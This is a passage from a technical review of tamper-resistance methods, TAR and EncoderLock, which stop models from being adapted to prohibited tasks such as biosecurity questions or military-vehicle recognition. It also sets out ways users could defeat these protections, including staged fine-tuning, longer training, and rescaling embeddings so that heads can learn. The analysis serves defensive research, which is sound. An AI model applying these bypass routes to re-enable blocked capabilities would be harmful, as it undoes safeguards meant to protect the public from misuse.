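They also replaced the outer loss. When they trained a language model to maximise the user's loss, as MLAC does, the loss rose sharply in the first few inner steps but stayed low in the later ones. An average over all steps can reward this, but a user cares only about the end of training. They add that maximising the loss can make training diverge, which MLAC's calibration should prevent in a two-class task. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, which is highest when the model gives every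 next word the same probability. Like calibration, this rewards making the model guess. With this loss, the simulated user eventually failed at every inner step.

The results suggest that the basic idea can work on a model of useful size, but with some loss of accuracy on other subjects. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the best of the four rival methods in the main comparison averaged 61.3%. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 54.7% on other subjects, compared with 67.3% for the unprotected model. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested permitted fine-tuning, which the BERT-tiny experiment did not. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1%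 to 30.1%.

The protection depended on which users the inner loop simulated. An early version of TAR failed against users who fine-tuned first on harmless data and then on biosecurity data. These users reached 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the inner loop, users who ran the attack for 500 steps reached only 29.7%. A developer can patch a known attack like this only before release.

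### Whether raising the cost is enough

Henderson and colleagues argue that a blocked model is useful even if a determined user can eventually adapt it. If the harmful use takes more data, computation and skill, fewer people will manage it, which leaves fewer for measures such as access controls to stop. This argument is reasonable for a user with few examples and little money. How widely it applies depends on how much more data, computation and skill the harmful use takes, and on how many users have to supply them.

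The user in the biographies experiment never has more than 200 examples, but more would be very easy to get. De-Arteaga and colleagues labeled hundreds of thousands of biographies by gender automatically, using the pronouns. A user could do the same, then replace the pronouns and train on the result. The experiment does not show how the blocked encoder would compare with a random network at 20,000 examples. Examples may be much harder to get for other prohibited tasks, and the argument is stronger in those cases.

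More training steps also take little compute for a model this small, though the evidence on their effect comes from later methods. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer loops held the user back for longer. With 64 inner-loop steps, the protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the user's examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six later defences for language models, not including MLAC, and found that longer training left the model more harmful than at release in all 72 runs.

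At most, task blocking aims to make fine-tuning a model on the blocked task as hard as training one from random weights. That is not very hard for BERT-tiny, which is small enough to train on a modest computer. It would be very hard for a model that took months to train, but blocking would then have to withstand a user willing to put a large part of that effort into fine-tuning. The BERT-tiny experiment gives little evidence of whether it could, because it stops at 1,000 steps and does not measure the computation required.

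Blocking may also hinder only the first person who adapts the model to the prohibited task. If they publish the new weights, others can download them instead of repeating the work.

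## EncoderLock with labelled examples of the prohibited domain

Task blocking has to withstand users who change every weight in the model, and simulating such users takes a lot of memory and computation. EncoderLock, which Ding and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2025, defends against a more limited user, who can train any head but cannot change the encoder. Simulating this user takes much less memory and computation. The developer freezes the encoder, trains a head on the prohibited data, changes the encoder so that this head performs badly, and repeats the process with a new head.

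The supervised version needs labelled examples of the prohibited domain, such as pictures of military vehicles labelled by type. Two other versions, for developers without labels or without real pictures, use a different loss.

### The assumed user

The user has black-box access to the encoder and about 10% of the prohibited dataset, with labels. For USPS, which has 7,291 training images, that is roughly 730 digits. The user can choose any head, learning rate and training algorithm. Ding and colleagues leave other attacks, such as stealing the model, out of scope.

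The developer can change the encoder in any way before release. Afterwards, the developer cannot inspect the user's data and knows nothing about the head. The assumption about data is cautious for an encoder behind an interface, because the images pass through the developer's servers and the developer could check them for tanks.

### The training loop

Training runs for up to 100 rounds. Each round goes as follows:

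1. Take one batch of authorised images and one of prohibited images, and compute the gradient of each loss with respect to every encoder weight.
2. Pick the 100 weights whose prohibited gradient is largest relative to their authorised gradient. Add them to the weights picked in earlier rounds.
3. Change only the picked weights, so that a combined loss falls. This loss rewards low authorised loss and high prohibited loss.
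4. Give a new head random starting weights and train it on the prohibited data, with the encoder frozen.
5. Measure the new head's accuracy on prohibited images kept aside for this purpose. Stop if it is below a chosen target, or if the number of changed weights exceeds the limit. Otherwise start the next round.

### Which weights to change

The score of encoder weight $\phi_i$ in step 2 is

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial L_P/\partial\phi_i}{\partial L_A/\partial\phi_i}\right|$$

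A high score means that a small change to the weight affects the prohibited loss much more than the authorised loss. Suppose one weight has a prohibited gradient of 0.4 and an authorised gradient of 0.2, and another has gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001. Their scores are 2 and 100, so the algorithm picks the second weight, even though the same small change to it affects the prohibited loss only one-fortieth as much. The developer may have to change such a weight a lot, or change many of them, to raise the prohibited loss much.

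Ding and colleagues give two reasons why this should work. First, different domains depend on different weights. In one layer of a small network trained on MNIST, the pattern of large gradients looked quite different for MNIST and USPS. Second, networks tend to have more weights than they need, so many can change with little loss of performance.

The score has several limits. It relies on gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes to the weights. It is computed from single batches, so a weight can score high just because its authorised gradient happened to be near zero on that batch. It also covers only two domains, so it does not spare weights that matter for another admissible domain.

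One experiment suggests that changing some of the picked weights without the others harms accuracy on the authorised domain. Ding and colleagues changed a random share of the picked weights and measured accuracy. Accuracy on the authorised and admissible domains fell most when they changed about half of the weights, and fell less when they changed all of them. They argue that the changes work in combination, so applying only half of them breaks connections that the full set preserves. If they are right, the encoder stays accurate on the authorised domain mainly because the loss in step 3 protects that accuracy, and less because the algorithm picked weights that the domain doesn't use.

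Changing 100 weights a round for 100 rounds alters at most 10,000 weights. Ding and colleagues tried changing between 1 and 200 weights a round, with MNIST as the authorised domain and USPS as the prohibited one. Training did not converge within 100 rounds when they changed too few weights a round. Changing more altered the encoder more than necessary and made it less useful in general.

EncoderLock changes well under 1% of the weights in both ResNet-18 and VGG-11. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11.4 million weights, the reported average was between 0.13 and 0.41 per thousand depending on the authorised domain, or at most about 4,700 weights. For VGG-11, with 133 million weights, it was between 0.43 and 2.50 per thousand. That would be 57,000 to 330,000 weights, far above the limit. Even if the shares refer only to the convolutional layers, which hold about 9 million weights, the highest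 share would be about 23,000 weights. The VGG-11 runs may have used a higher limit than the default settings imply.

### The loss

The combined loss in step 3 is

$$L_{\text{EL}}=L_A+\ln\!\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{L_A}{L_P}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number, 1,000 by default. Suppose that the authorised loss is 0.02. If the prohibited head is nearly always right, with a loss of 0.1, the second term is $\ln 201=5.30$. If the head only guesses among ten digits, its loss is 2.3 and the term falls to 2.27. If the head is confidently wrong, with a loss of 10, the term is 1.10.

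NTL subtracts a multiple of the prohibited loss from the authorised loss. Ding and colleagues argue that this becomes unstable when the two losses differ greatly in size, because an authorised loss near zero is easily swamped. Their version depends on the ratio of the losses. When $\alpha L_A$ is much larger than $L_P$, the second term is approximately

$$\ln\alpha+\ln L_A-\ln L_P$$

so doubling the prohibited loss is worth about as much as halving the authorised loss. This makes damage to the authorised domain expensive. In the example with a guessing head, if the authorised loss rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the combined loss rises by 0.38. The prohibited loss would have to climb from 2.3 to about 3.5 to make up for it.

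The approximation also shows that a large $\alpha$ mostly adds a constant, which has no effect on training. This may be why authorised accuracy stayed at its original level for every value of $\alpha$ that Ding and colleagues tried. But a small $\alpha$ weakens the protection. With $\alpha=1$, the second term in the example is only 0.18 when the head is nearly always right and 0.009 when it guesses, so raising the prohibited loss reduces this term much less than it would with a large $\alpha$.

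Unlike NTL and the calibrated loss that Henderson and colleagues use, this loss has no cap. In the example, it falls by a further 1.17 as $L_P$ rises from 2.3, the loss of a head that guesses, to 10. The developer can therefore still lower the loss by making the current head confidently wrong, which need not remove any information from the embeddings. The effect shrinks as $L_P$ grows. Raising $L_P$ from 2.3 to 3.3 lowers the loss by 0.32, while raising it from 10 to 11 lowers the loss by only 0.06.

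### A new head every round

Steps 4 and 5 carry out the inner search over heads that NTL lacks. Ding and colleagues call this self-challenging training.

No second derivatives are needed here, although MLAC could not do without them. Let $\theta^*$ be the best head for the encoder $\phi$, and let $V(\phi)=L_P(\phi,\theta^*)$ be its loss. If the encoder changes slightly, the best head changes too, and the chain rule gives

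$$\frac{dV}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}$$

At the best head, $\partial L_P/\partial\theta$ is zero, so the last term vanishes and the developer can hold the trained head fixed and still get the right direction for the encoder. MLAC's simulated user usually stops before reaching the best result and also changes the encoder, so the corresponding terms don't vanish.

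This argument holds when changes to the encoder are small and the head is optimal. In practice, the encoder may change a lot within a round, and training can make the current head fail by, for example, swapping the embeddings of two digits. The next head then scores high in step 5, and the loop continues.

However, the stopping rule relies on one head per round and does not distinguish between a head that had nothing to learn and one whose training failed. If training sometimes fails by chance, the loop will stop at the first failure. A developer could reduce this risk by training several heads each round and using the best one. Ding and colleagues do not state the accuracy target they used.

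Training took between 0.1 and 6 hours on a graphics card, depending on the network and the dataset. It happens once, and the protected encoder runs as fast as the original.

### Results on digits

Ding and colleagues used the same five datasets of digits as the work on NTL. They fine-tuned pre-trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 models on the authorised set, then protected each encoder with 1,000 training images. To measure accuracy, they trained new heads on 10% of the training data and tested them on the full test set.

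The table gives percentage accuracies before and after protection. Ding and colleagues prohibited each of the other four digit sets separately, and the prohibited columns are averages over those four sets, calculated from their reported figures.

| Authorised | VGG-11, authorised | VGG-11, prohibited | ResNet-18, authorised | ResNet-18, prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 → 99.3 | 69.5 → 14.8 | 99.5 → 99.1 | 69.4 → 17.6 |
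| USPS | 97.9 → 94.9 | 77.1 → 15.1 | 96.1 → 95.7 | 61.6 → 12.7 |
| SVHN | 94.0 → 90.5 | 89.1 → 20.9 | 91.1 → 90.1 | 86.1 → 11.7 |
| MNIST-M | 94.2 → 92.7 | 83.3 → 20.7 | 91.5 → 90.4 | 79.3 → 15.6 |
| SYN-D | 99.8 → 98.9 | 88.2 → 30.3 | 99.4 → 97.8 | 85.9 → 14.9 |

These results are far better than those of the older methods under the same test. With MNIST-M authorised and USPS prohibited, authorised accuracy on VGG-11 fell only from 94.2% to 93.5%, and the PPI is

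$$\frac{94.7/17.8}{94.2/93.5}=\frac{5.32}{1.007}\approx 5.3$$

compared with 1.06 for NTL and 0.74 for CUTI-domain.

The hardest pair was SYN-D authorised and SVHN prohibited. A new head on VGG-11 still reached 41.42% accuracy on SVHN, down from 90.40%, and one on ResNet-18 reached 30.70%. Both sets show coloured digits on busy backgrounds, so an encoder that works well on one already has most of the features needed for the other. The type of network also affects accuracy on the prohibited domain. With SYN-D authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, accuracy on MNIST-M was 40.91% with VGG-11 and 9.95% with ResNet-18.

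Ding and colleagues also tested the case where users bring a new set of labels. With MNIST authorised and CIFAR-100 prohibited, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.19%. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, so guessing gives 1%. This is probably close to the easiest case, because an encoder can lose nearly all its ability to distinguish photographs and still classify MNIST's plain digits.

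With EMNIST prohibited instead, accuracy fell only to 32.04%, which is about fifteen times chance for its 47 classes of handwritten characters. Prohibiting CIFAR-100 was also harder when CIFAR-10 was authorised, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of similar photographs.

Ding and colleagues measured the similarity of the datasets by comparing their average embeddings from another pre-trained network, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The two hard pairs with new labels scored 0.94 and 0.97, but in less extreme cases the measure is a poor guide to how hard a domain is to block. SYN-D was closer to USPS (0.89) than to SVHN (0.77), yet with SYN-D authorised, USPS was much easier to block than SVHN, and accuracy on USPS fell to 18.68% with VGG-11.

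### Results on photographs

The test closest to the running example used ResNet-18, with ImageNette as the authorised domain and a set of military vehicle images as the prohibited one. ImageNette is a small selection of ImageNet photographs that includes English springer spaniels. Accuracy fell from 60.55% to 11.48% on the military vehicles and from 96.59% to 94.17% on ImageNette.

Ding and colleagues also tested three admissible domains (ordinary vehicles, animals, and weapons from a computer game). Performance fell most on the weapons, and only slightly more on the ordinary vehicles than on the animals. To investigate why, they highlighted the parts of a picture that most influenced its classification. For a tank, the highlighted part moved from the gun barrel to the tracks after protection, and the head misclassified the tank as an armoured support vehicle. An encoder that relies less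 on barrels would plausibly also be worse at distinguishing rifles. A ban on tanks may therefore affect delivery vans less than their shape suggests, although one highlighted picture is weak evidence for this explanation.

They then protected DINO, an early member of the series that led to DINOv3. DINO is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, and its pre-training took about 2.6 days on 16 graphics cards. With ImageNette authorised and a linear head, results varied widely between prohibited domains:

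- On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 73.50% to 10.53%.
- On CIFAR-10 it fell from 74.99% to 36.70%.
- On MNIST it fell from 92.06% to 47.56%.
- On CIFAR-100 it fell from 53.31% to 12.07%, and accuracy on ImageNette fell from 87.26% to 82.62%.

In a separate test with the military vehicles, supervised EncoderLock reduced DINO's accuracy to 21.56%. These results show that the method can work on a larger encoder with a different design, but less reliably than on the digit networks. A head that classifies 47.56% of MNIST digits correctly is still nearly five times as accurate as random guessing. DINO's original weights are already public, so a developer would need to apply the method to a model whose unprotected weights are not.

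### Damage to admissible domains

On the digit sets, the damage to admissible domains ranged from none to almost total. The table shows seven pairs on VGG-11 for which Ding and colleagues report accuracy on the three remaining digit sets. It lists the sets with the largest and smallest relative drops.

| Authorised → prohibited | Prohibited accuracy | Worst-hit admissible set | Least-hit admissible set |
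|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7 → 19.7 | MNIST, 95.3 → 12.0 | SYN-D, 97.0 → 84.8 |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 71.5 → 14.6 | MNIST, 95.3 → 17.3 | USPS, 92.7 → 93.1 |
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4 → 8.5 | SYN-D, 69.6 → 14.5 | SVHN, 43.7 → 19.6 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 68.2 → 23.2 | SVHN, 43.7 → 19.6 | USPS, 96.4 → 69.3 |
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2 → 15.6 | SVHN, 58.2 → 31.2 | MNIST, 97.7 → 81.2 |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 94.7 → 17.8 | SVHN, 53.8 → 39.3 | MNIST, 98.9 → 98.8 |
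| USPS → SYN-D | 87.1 → 16.9 | SVHN, 58.2 → 45.7 | MNIST, 97.7 → 96.8 |

With SVHN authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 12.0%, lower than the accuracy left on USPS. If we take MNIST as the domain to keep, the PPI is only 0.59. Accuracy on SVHN also fell, from 94.0% to 87.3%. A developer who checked only USPS would count this encoder as a success, even though it would be useless for permitted work on handwritten digits.

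The authorised domain explains part of the pattern. Accuracy on MNIST was preserved when MNIST-M was authorised, because MNIST-M contains the same digits with backgrounds added. When MNIST was authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy on all three other datasets fell by more than half. NTL reduced their accuracy less for the same pair, though it also failed to block USPS.

Other results are harder to explain. Prohibiting MNIST-M with SVHN authorised ruined the encoder's performance on MNIST but did not affect it on USPS, although both datasets consist of plain handwritten digits. Ding and colleagues point out that the weights that matter for a prohibited domain often matter for similar admissible domains too, and that the training does nothing to preserve performance on those domains. A developer probably cannot predict which admissible domains will suffer and would have to test them one by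 one. Adding a few of the most valuable admissible domains to the authorised data might help.

Individual figures need some caution. When SVHN is authorised and MNIST-M is prohibited, accuracy on MNIST-M is 32.17% in the main results but 14.6% in the comparison above. The two figures probably come from different training runs, in which case accuracy can differ by many percentage points between runs.

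### Sixteen heads

To test whether another head could get round the protection, Ding and colleagues trained 16 heads on one protected VGG-11 encoder, with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited. The heads had one to four layers and 0.25 million to 136 million weights. All of them scored between 99.09% and 99.36% on MNIST, but none scored above 17.89% on USPS, compared with about 96% before protection. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that self-challenging training works against many kinds of head.

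However, the 16 heads produced only four different scores on USPS, each matching the share of one digit in the 2,007-image USPS test set.

| Accuracy on USPS | Heads with this accuracy | Matching digit | Test images of this digit | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.89% | 12 | 0 | 359 | 16.4% |
| 13.15% | 2 | 1 | 264 | 13.8% |
| 9.87% | 1 | 2 | 198 | 10.0% |
| 8.47% | 1 | 6 | 170 | 9.1% |

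A head that predicts "0" for every image gets exactly 359 of 2,007 right, or 17.89%. It is very unlikely that 16 heads would all match the accuracy of a constant prediction by chance, so each head almost certainly predicted a single class for every image.

If the embeddings contained no information about the digits, a well-trained head would also predict the same digit for every image, but that digit would be the most common one in its training data, which for USPS is 0. Twelve heads did always predict "0". The two that always predicted "1" might also be well trained if their training sample happened to contain more ones than zeros. The two that always predicted "2" and "6" almost certainly are not, because those digits are much rarer. The head that always predicted "6" could have doubled its accuracy by always predicting "0", which requires no information from the embedding. Its training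 must have failed, and the training of the other heads may have failed too.

Training can fail even when the embeddings still contain the information needed for the task. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and the protected encoder puts every prohibited 3 at 5.00001 and every prohibited 8 at 5.00002. A threshold between the two values separates the digits perfectly, but a head trained in the usual way improves extremely slowly because the inputs are almost identical. Ding and colleagues stopped training a head when its results had not improved for a while, so they would probably have stopped this one before it learnt anything. A user could instead subtract the mean from all embeddings and divide by their standard deviation. If the two digits are equally common, this turns the values into −1 and 1, and an ordinary head can then learn the task at once.

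An adaptive user would try this early. The user could also classify each image by the labels of the most similar embeddings, without any gradient training. Ding and colleagues report neither test. Both require little compute and fit their threat model, since the user needs only the embeddings.

The method's design makes this worry more serious. The loss keeps falling when the current head does worse than guessing, and the loop stops as soon as a new head fails for any reason. Together, these two features could favour embeddings on which ordinary training breaks down, even if a lot of information remains. The same score of 8.47% also appears in the main results for USPS, once with VGG-11 and MNIST authorised and once with ResNet-18 and SYN-D authorised, so the problem may not be confined to this one encoder.

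Some evidence counts against failed training as the explanation of the lower accuracy. When Ding and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, with MNIST-M authorised and USPS prohibited, the USPS digits no longer formed the clear clusters that remained under NTL and CUTI-domain. However, reducing very long vectors to two numbers can hide small differences. Scores such as 41.42% on SVHN also show that some heads learned something on protected encoders, which makes failed training a less likely explanation for those pairs.

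Ding and colleagues also increased the user's data from 10% of the prohibited dataset to all of it. Accuracy on the prohibited domain stayed low, although the protection weakened slightly. This would be a strong result if the heads had trained properly, but more examples would not necessarily have helped if training failed because of scale.

### When the encoder counts as secure

Ding and colleagues' security criterion requires that probing do no better than training from scratch and that authorised accuracy drop by less than 2%. They applied it to three pairs of domains on VGG-11: MNIST authorised with USPS prohibited, the reverse, and MNIST-M authorised with USPS prohibited. Authorised accuracy fell by 0.07%, 0.25% and 0.17%. In all three cases, heads on the protected encoder were less accurate than a network trained from scratch, while heads on the unprotected encoder were more accurate.

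Several of the other results would not meet the 2% limit. In relative terms, average accuracy on the authorised domain fell by 3.8% on VGG-11 when that domain was SVHN and by 3.0% when it was USPS. It fell by 2.5% in the test with military vehicles, and by 5.3% on DINO when CIFAR-100 was prohibited. The three pairs in the security analysis were among the easier ones.

The comparison with training from scratch also depends on how good a head the user trains. If a user could recover the digits by rescaling the embeddings, the protected encoder might beat the network trained from scratch after all.

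The criterion does not cover a user who trains the whole network starting from the protected weights, because the black-box assumption excludes this. EncoderLock changes at most a few weights in every thousand, and its training loop does nothing to make those changes hard to reverse, because the simulated user never changes the encoder.

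## EncoderLock without labels or without any examples

Supervised EncoderLock needs labelled pictures of the prohibited domain to train a new head each round. Labels can be expensive, since someone who can tell one armoured vehicle from another has to look at every picture. Some developers have no pictures, only a phrase in their terms of use that names the prohibited domain. Ding and colleagues offer an unsupervised version of EncoderLock for developers with unlabelled pictures, and a zero-shot version for those with only a description of the domain's theme. Both versions assume the same user as before, who can train any head but cannot change the encoder.

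### Contrastive loss

Without labels, the developer cannot measure how well a head classifies the prohibited pictures, so the unsupervised version uses a contrastive loss, which researchers normally use to train encoders on unlabelled images. If a photograph of a tank is cropped, colour-shifted or blurred, the altered copy still shows the same tank. A good encoder should therefore give the copy nearly the same embedding as the original, and a different photograph a different embedding.

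For a batch of $N$ images, let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $\tilde z_i$ the embedding of its altered copy. Let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is

$$L^{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{s(z_i,\tilde z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(z_i,\tilde z_j)}$$

The fraction compares an image's similarity to its own copy with its total similarity to all $N$ copies. If each image matches its own copy perfectly and is at right angles to all the others, every fraction is 1 and the loss is 0. If all the embeddings point in the same direction, every fraction is $1/N$ and the loss is $\ln N$, or about 4.6 for 100 images. (The formula breaks down if a similarity is negative. The usual form of the loss avoids this by taking the exponential of each similarity first.)

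Ordinary training lowers this loss on every image. Unsupervised EncoderLock lowers it on authorised images and raises it on prohibited ones. It does so by replacing the log-ratio term of the supervised loss with

$$\ln\!\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{L^{\text{con}}_A}{L^{\text{con}}_P}\right)$$

This term falls when authorised images become easier to tell apart or prohibited images become harder to. Each round, the developer picks 200 weights by their effect on the two contrastive losses and changes those weights to lower the total loss. If training succeeded completely, every tank would have the same embedding as every army lorry, and no head could separate them. In a presentation of the work, Ding and colleagues call this "latent space collapse".

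However, the contrastive loss measures how well the encoder separates individual images, while a head only needs the classes to be separate. Suppose a batch contains ten pictures of each digit, and the encoder gives all pictures of the same digit one embedding, at right angles to those of the other digits. Each picture then matches ten identical embeddings equally well, so the loss is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. This is half the value for full collapse, yet a head could still classify the digits very easily.

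The ratio does little to prevent this. With $\alpha=10$ and an authorised contrastive loss of 1, the term is 2.40 when the prohibited loss is also 1. It falls to 1.68 when each digit has shrunk to its own point, and to 1.15 when all the digits have merged. More than half of the improvement can come before the encoder loses any information about the digits. Training may not follow this path, but a developer could not tell from the falling loss whether it had.

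### Whether new heads are still necessary

Ding and colleagues claim that the unsupervised version is "always robust to different downstream heads" because it changes the embeddings directly, so they leave out the new head that supervised training uses each round. The argument has some merit, because a loss that involves no head cannot fall only because one head has failed. But leaving out the heads also removes the only test of whether class information remains.

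The paper's own results contradict the claim for several pairs of domains. The table shows the percentage accuracy of newly trained heads on prohibited digits after protection. Each figure is the mean of the reported accuracies on the four prohibited sets.

| Authorised | VGG-11, with labels | VGG-11, without labels | ResNet-18, with labels | ResNet-18, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
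| USPS | 15.1 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 22.4 |
| SVHN | 20.9 | 45.7 | 11.7 | 33.1 |
| MNIST-M | 20.7 | 40.2 | 15.6 | 24.3 |
| SYN-D | 30.3 | 66.5 | 14.9 | 30.1 |

With MNIST authorised, labels made little difference. With SYN-D authorised, the protection mostly failed on VGG-11, where accuracy fell only from 97.13% to 76.68% on MNIST, from 90.40% to 75.31% on SVHN and from 93.57% to 86.75% on USPS. Protection was weakest with SVHN authorised and SYN-D prohibited. A new head still reached 94.01% on VGG-11, down from 96.96%, and 88.90% on ResNet-18, whereas supervised EncoderLock had reduced these accuracies to 15.66% and 10.45%.

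These are the default heads, which a user would probably try first. Ding and colleagues also plotted the embeddings during training, with MNIST authorised and MNIST-M prohibited. They acknowledge that some small clusters of the same digit remained and that a new head can use them. They report the test of 16 different heads only for the supervised version.

The failures on VGG-11 are worst when the authorised digits have colours and backgrounds. The loss rewards the encoder for telling authorised pictures apart in any way, including by background, colour and position. Features that tell house numbers apart are likely to tell synthetic digits apart too. With labels, the developer can aim more directly at the features that distinguish one digit from another.

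Another possibility is that the training did too little. On VGG-11 with SVHN as the authorised set, SVHN accuracy rose slightly without labels, from 94.04% to 94.33%, but fell by about 3.5 percentage points with labels. Ding and colleagues conclude that the unsupervised version preserves authorised accuracy better but blocks less well. It preserved more accuracy for four of the five authorised sets on VGG-11, but for only one on ResNet-18.

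Some of the low accuracies may also understate what a user could achieve with the encoder. The results of the 16 supervised heads matched a constant answer, but none of the eight unsupervised results on USPS does, so the predictions of these eight heads did depend on the embeddings. Still, five of the eight scored below 17.89%, the accuracy of always answering "0". Those five heads had either trained badly or overfitted to their few examples, so the best possible head would do better.

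The unsupervised version did have one striking success. With SVHN authorised and USPS prohibited, supervised EncoderLock had ruined performance on MNIST, an admissible set. Without labels, accuracy fell to 17.1% on USPS but only from 95.3% to 94.2% on MNIST. With MNIST as the domain to be kept, the PPI is

$$\frac{92.7/17.1}{95.3/94.2}=\frac{5.42}{1.01}\approx 5.4$$

compared with 0.59 for the supervised version. With USPS authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, the order was reversed. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.7% to 60.5% without labels but only to 81.2% with them. Neither version is reliably gentler on admissible domains.

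Leaving out the heads doesn't save time either. For photographs on ResNet-18, the timed steps (apparently of a single round) took about 114 seconds with labels and 457 seconds without, because the contrastive loss is slower to compute. A developer could label a few hundred prohibited pictures just for testing and train several heads on them at the end. This would have revealed the failures with SYN-D and SVHN with a small fraction of the labelling that a full training set needs.

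### From a theme to a set of pictures

Terms of use usually describe prohibited uses in words, as Meta's licence does. Zero-shot EncoderLock turns a theme of this kind into pictures and then runs the unsupervised method on them. For military vehicles, the process goes as follows:

1. GPT-4, a language model, writes ten prompts that describe things within the theme.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes pictures from each prompt.
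3. A pre-trained image encoder embeds the pictures, and the developer computes how similar the pictures from each pair of prompts are.
4. GPT-4 receives these similarities and rewrites the prompts whose pictures are too alike. The developer then generates new pictures and repeats the comparison.
5. The process stops when all the pairs are dissimilar or the similarity no longer falls. The last set of 1,000 pictures becomes the prohibited domain.

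In one round, for example, the pictures of an antique cannon and a futuristic tank were very similar because both have a barrel. GPT-4 replaced the prompts with "Artillery System" and "Combat Vehicles".

The revision step should stop the developer from training on many near-copies of one tank. But the comparison measures only how much the prompts differ from each other, not whether they still fit the theme, so an off-theme prompt would also lower the similarity. Only GPT-4 keeps the prompts on the subject, and some of them drifted. The first list already included a nuclear-powered submarine and a "cyberpunk hoverbike". In the revised list, the submarine had become a "Deep Sea Explorer" and a stealth bomber had become a surveillance plane.

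Each picture has a known prompt, which the method doesn't use as a label. The developer could treat the ten prompts as ten classes and run supervised EncoderLock on them, with a new head each round. These classes would not match the ones a user cares about, but they would allow a test against new heads.

### The military-vehicle experiment

Ding and colleagues compared all the versions on ResNet-18, with ImageNette as the authorised domain and real pictures of military vehicles as the prohibited one. For the zero-shot version, they tried three lists of ten prompts: GPT-4's first list, the revised list, and one written by military enthusiasts. They trained new heads on the real pictures in every case. The relative drops in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies.

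| What the developer used | Accuracy on military vehicles (%) | Relative drop (%) | Accuracy on ImageNette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.55 | – | 96.59 |
| Real pictures with labels | 11.48 | 81 | 94.17 |
| Real pictures without labels | 18.34 | 70 | 93.43 |
| Revised GPT-4 prompts | 23.69 | 61 | 92.86 |
| First GPT-4 prompts | 38.61 | 36 | above 92.86 |
| Manual prompts | 41.81 | 31 | above 92.86 |

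The revised prompts came within about five percentage points of training on real unlabelled pictures, even though the method used no real pictures of the prohibited domain. However, in the three cases with an exact figure, accuracy on ImageNette fell by 2.5%, 3.3% and 3.9% in relative terms, more than the 2% that Ding and colleagues allow in their own definition of a secure encoder.

The manual prompts did worst, which is surprising because they seem closest to the real pictures. They include a tank, an armoured personnel carrier, self-propelled artillery and several support vehicles. Ding and colleagues argue that the manual prompts and GPT-4's first prompts were not general enough to describe the whole domain. An image generator may produce similar pictures for ten kinds of armoured vehicle, so training on them might affect only a few features. Training on submarines and planes might cause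 wider changes, some of which also affect tanks.

If this is right, the revised prompts worked partly because they were less precise, so they may also restrict uses the developer wants to leave alone. Chance may also have played a part. Ding and colleagues tried one list of each kind, so it is unclear whether another set of manual prompts would have done as badly. The gap of about three percentage points between the manual prompts and GPT-4's first list is too small to show whether people or GPT-4 generally write better prompts.

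Ding and colleagues do not state how many types of vehicle the military set contains, so the remaining accuracies are hard to judge. If there were ten equally common types, guessing would give 10%. The supervised version would then be close to chance, while the revised prompts would leave a head more than twice as accurate as guessing. If there were five equally common types, guessing would give 20%, and both 11.48% and 18.34% would be below chance, suggesting that the heads were badly trained. The paper also does not report how well a network trained from scratch would do on these pictures, so we can't tell whether a user would still benefit from the protected encoder.

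On DINO, the larger vision transformer, the order was slightly different. Accuracy on the military vehicles was lowest after unsupervised training, at 18.15%, compared with 21.56% after supervised training and 29.26% with the zero-shot version. The supervised version preserved accuracy on ImageNette best.

### Picture quality

The zero-shot version also depends on how good the generated pictures are. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and more steps usually give a cleaner picture. Ding and colleagues varied the number of steps, using the revised prompts throughout, and compared encoders with similar accuracy on ImageNette (about 92% to 93%).

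| Generator steps | Accuracy on military vehicles (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 46.25 |
| 10 | 37.56 |
| 20 | 25.60 |
| 50 | 23.69 |

With five steps per picture, the revised prompts protected less well than the manual prompts did with good pictures. Most of the benefit from adding steps came by 20. Fifty steps are slower, at 0.8 pictures a second compared with 8.2 for five steps, but a thousand pictures still take only about 21 minutes, so a developer has little reason to save time by using fewer steps.

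In a separate test, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the finished pictures. Accuracy on the military vehicles rose from 23.69% without noise to 32.02%, 37.13% and 46.30% at noise levels of 1, 5 and 10. If these levels are standard deviations on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the lowest would be almost invisible, yet accuracy was more than eight percentage points higher with it. The method may be very sensitive to fine detail in the pictures, or accuracy may vary a lot between training runs. If accuracy does vary that much, the differences between prompt lists are also less certain than they look.

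Better generators might narrow the remaining gap between synthetic and real pictures. They can't help much if the prompts describe the wrong things.

### Weapons, vans and animals

The three admissible domains in this experiment were chosen for their relation to the words "military vehicle". The ordinary vehicles (ten classes, including sedans and buses) relate to "vehicle", and the weapons (11 classes of gun from a computer game) relate to "military". The animals (ten classes, including chickens and butterflies) have no obvious connection to either word.

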